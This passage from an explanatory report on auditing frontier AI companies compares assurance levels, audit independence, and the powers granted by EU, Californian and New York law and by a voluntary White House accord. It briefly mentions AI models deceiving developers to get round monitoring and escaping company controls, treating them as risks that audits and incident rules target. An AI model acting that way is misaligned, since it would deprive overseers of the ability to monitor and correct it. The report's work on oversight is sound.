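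Paying evaluators from a central fund would probably help less in AI, because the best-known evaluators depend on the companies more for access than for money. A public fund could pay METR's staff without giving them any right to enter OpenAI's offices. The fund would need to come with guaranteed access that a company can't withdraw after a bad report. It would also need permanent funding, unlike the Gujarat experiment, whose researchers raised money for their own study.

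Random assignment is harder with so few AI evaluators. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, all certified to do the same job, but an expert in virology can't replace an expert in models' internal workings. An evaluator drawn at random might also have personal ties to the company. A regulator could still draw at random from a short list of qualified teams for each kind of risk, or at least pick the team rather than let the company choose.

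Repeating measurements would be useful wherever there is something definite to measure. A second team could rerun a random sample of an evaluator's tests, or recount the incidents in a sample of monitoring logs. Even a modest rate of checking can deter cheating. If an auditor falsified one reading at each of 15 plants and someone independently rechecked 20% of readings, they would have about a 96% chance of checking at least one false reading.

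Many of AI evaluators' conclusions are interpretations rather than measurements. METR, for example, was interpreting uncertain evidence when it attributed about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration to AI. If a second team had reached a different figure, that would not have shown that METR was dishonest or even wrong. Paying evaluators for accuracy on such questions would mean paying them to agree with whoever checked their work. It would be more useful to have two teams assess the same evidence separately and publish both conclusions.

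There is also no evidence that AI evaluators invent results, as many of Gujarat's auditors apparently did. The likelier problems are narrow scope and gentle wording, which repeating the tests would not reveal. The Hugging Face investigators, for example, admitted that there was influence on the drafting.

### Four levels of audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes that outside auditors should check AI companies' safety and security claims using non-public information, much as financial auditors check accounts. The audits would cover the whole company, including models used only internally. The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

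| Level | Typical length | What an outsider could conclude | What might remain hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Standard tests found no obvious danger in one system | Skills that need expert elicitation; practice that differs from the documents; anything the company conceals |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | In the areas sampled, the company ran its tests as described and followed its own rules | Problems outside the sample; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
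| AAL-3, high | Several years | Serious safety gaps, major secret training runs and most concealment would have come to light | Deception that also compromises the monitoring or the hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The company is keeping to agreed limits even if it is trying hard to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in trusted cryptography |

An AAL-1 audit of OpenAI in June 2026 would probably not have uncovered the decision to let a run continue after the alert on the 27th. AAL-1 auditors focus on one system and take most of the company's statements on trust. AAL-2 auditors would read a sample of records about how staff passed warnings upwards, and would ask staff how they make decisions in practice. They might have found the problem if their sample had included that alert or a similar one.

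The levels also help show how little a short review can establish. METR had 10 business days with Opus 5.5, which is at the bottom of the range for AAL-1. Its later arrangement at Anthropic gives it access to staff and documents that is closer to AAL-2, but AAL-3 would require authority to examine any system, process or decision.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all developers of advanced models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In January they thought AAL-1 was achievable immediately and AAL-2 by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might be ready during 2027 if significant investment began soon, but were very unsure. AAL-4 borrows from the methods used to verify compliance with arms-control treaties, and would include surprise inspections and tests for hardware tampering.

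Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors be more independent at each higher level. At every level, auditors would disclose conflicts of interest, and their pay could not depend on the result. AAL-2 adds waiting periods for people who move between auditors and companies, and requires auditors to have varied sources of income. From AAL-3, the money must come from somewhere other than the company under audit. The lead auditor should hold no shares in that company. The proposal is more flexible for specialists, because excluding every expert who owns shares in an AI company could leave too few auditors.

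Another of their rules is that if a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should treat the refusal as evidence against it, as financial auditors may do. Companies would then gain less by withholding information. Readers usually can't draw the same conclusion from a company's silence, because they know much less about what it had to hide than an auditor who asked for a specific record and was refused.

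Several contributors to the proposal work for organisations that would conduct these audits, including Apollo, METR and Transluce. They therefore have an interest in a larger market for audits, though the stricter rules would also constrain them. The framework is useful even to readers who reject its recommendations, because it requires auditors to state what their audits could not have detected.

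### What governments can compel

NPR reported that no law in force in September 2026 required third-party evaluation of advanced AI models. An Illinois law will require audits starting in 2028. Other laws give governments different powers, which the table compares with the voluntary White House Accord.

| Measure | What it requires or allows | Who evaluates | Penalty for misleading safety statements |
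|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, powers over general-purpose models since August 2026 | The European Commission can demand documents and access to a model, and can restrict or withdraw it | The Commission, or independent experts it appoints | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for misleading answers to its requests |
| California's SB 53 | Large developers must publish a safety framework and reports on new models, and report critical incidents | Companies, which must disclose any role outsiders played | Up to $1 million per violation |
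| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar disclosures, with serious incidents reported within 72 hours | Companies | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
| White House Accord | No legal duty | An outside auditor or evaluator that the company hires | None |

The EU has the strongest power to obtain evidence, because the Commission can choose the evaluator and the company can't refuse access without risking a fine. But the Commission can evaluate a model only to check compliance when the company's documents aren't enough, or to investigate a serious risk, so it will probably never evaluate most models. The AI Act's duties also apply to models that companies place on the EU market, so they may not cover a research prototype like the one involved in the Hugging Face attack.

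California's law deals more directly with the public documents that outsiders read. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a company manages it, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. A prosecutor may struggle to prove that a carefully qualified sentence in a system card misled anyone. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, whereas a company with $20 billion in annual revenue could face a fine of $600 million under the EU's 3% rule.

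California's duty to report incidents is limited. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical incident if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get round monitoring can also count, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A break-in that only exposes data might therefore not qualify.

California's legislature has also considered two bills about auditors. As drafted in 2025, AB 1405 provided for a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. The original SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify models, and would have given developers of certified models some protection against lawsuits. That protection would encourage companies to seek certification, but also make a lenient certifier more valuable to them. Gujarat's experience suggests that the state should then assign the certifier rather than let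 companies choose.

The Accord relies on companies' own choices. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a one-page document that sets out four layers: internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it names no common auditor and sets no single testing method. The companies are to work out standards among themselves.

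According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed in December to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They also aim to have an independent board committee meet by the end of January to review compliance. Outsiders can check whether a company meets these deadlines, but the Accord sets no penalty for missing them. A company that falsely claimed to have complied might still be sued for deceiving the public, which is one of California's allegations against OpenAI.

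Governments could also use powers they already have. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue that existing US law on procurement and on measuring the performance of public programmes provides enough authority for more rigorous evaluation. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits of the AI companies they buy from. Such a requirement wouldn't bind a company without public contracts, but it would let an agency demand evidence without waiting for a new law.

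### Objections to compulsory audits

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit could cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year. These estimates may be too low, because the three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack for six days used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models, not counting salaries. The largest companies could afford even several times the estimated cost, but it could be a serious burden on a small developer, so it makes sense to require deeper audits only of the companies with the most capable models.

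Companies also worry that auditors will leak their secrets, especially if the auditors work for competitors. In company takeovers, firms limit this risk by letting a small "clean team" study confidential documents while staying out of decisions where that knowledge could create a conflict. AI auditors could work on the company's premises and computers, with legal penalties for leaks. Secure hardware might eventually help too, but Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried one such system only on small models that weren't in commercial use. No arrangement removes the risk completely, but the risk is easier to justify when an audit examines an important claim, such as whether a company's models can escape its controls, than when it collects documents in case they prove useful.

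Audits can also become a formality, as they already had in Gujarat, where the regulator largely ignored reports it considered unreliable. Industry went to court to abolish the audits, arguing that the regulator didn't act on them. Better incentives for auditors helped to solve the problem, and the plants presumably cut their emissions because they expected the regulator to act on more accurate reports. Its penalties included cutting off a plant's electricity. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) similarly warns that embedded evaluations of AI may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions.

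A formal audit could make matters worse by giving a company a certificate to show its customers. AISI considers the science too immature for an independent evaluation to certify that a system is safe. The best reply is for auditors to certify narrower claims, such as that a company ran the tests it described and followed its own release rules. Brundage and colleagues also propose that audit findings lapse when the model or its safeguards change materially. They would create a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees US financial auditors.

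The last common objection is that regulators don't understand AI well enough to supervise auditors. This is partly right, because a regulator that hires outside experts will be choosing from the same small group as the companies. But choosing an evaluator from an approved list, paying a fixed fee and picking at random which results to recheck don't require much technical knowledge. In Gujarat, engineering colleges did the rechecking but none of the original audits in the experiment. AISI could do the rechecking for AI, since it has already tested several companies' models. Regulators will need more expertise to decide what to do about a bad result, particularly when the company's engineers insist that the risk is low.
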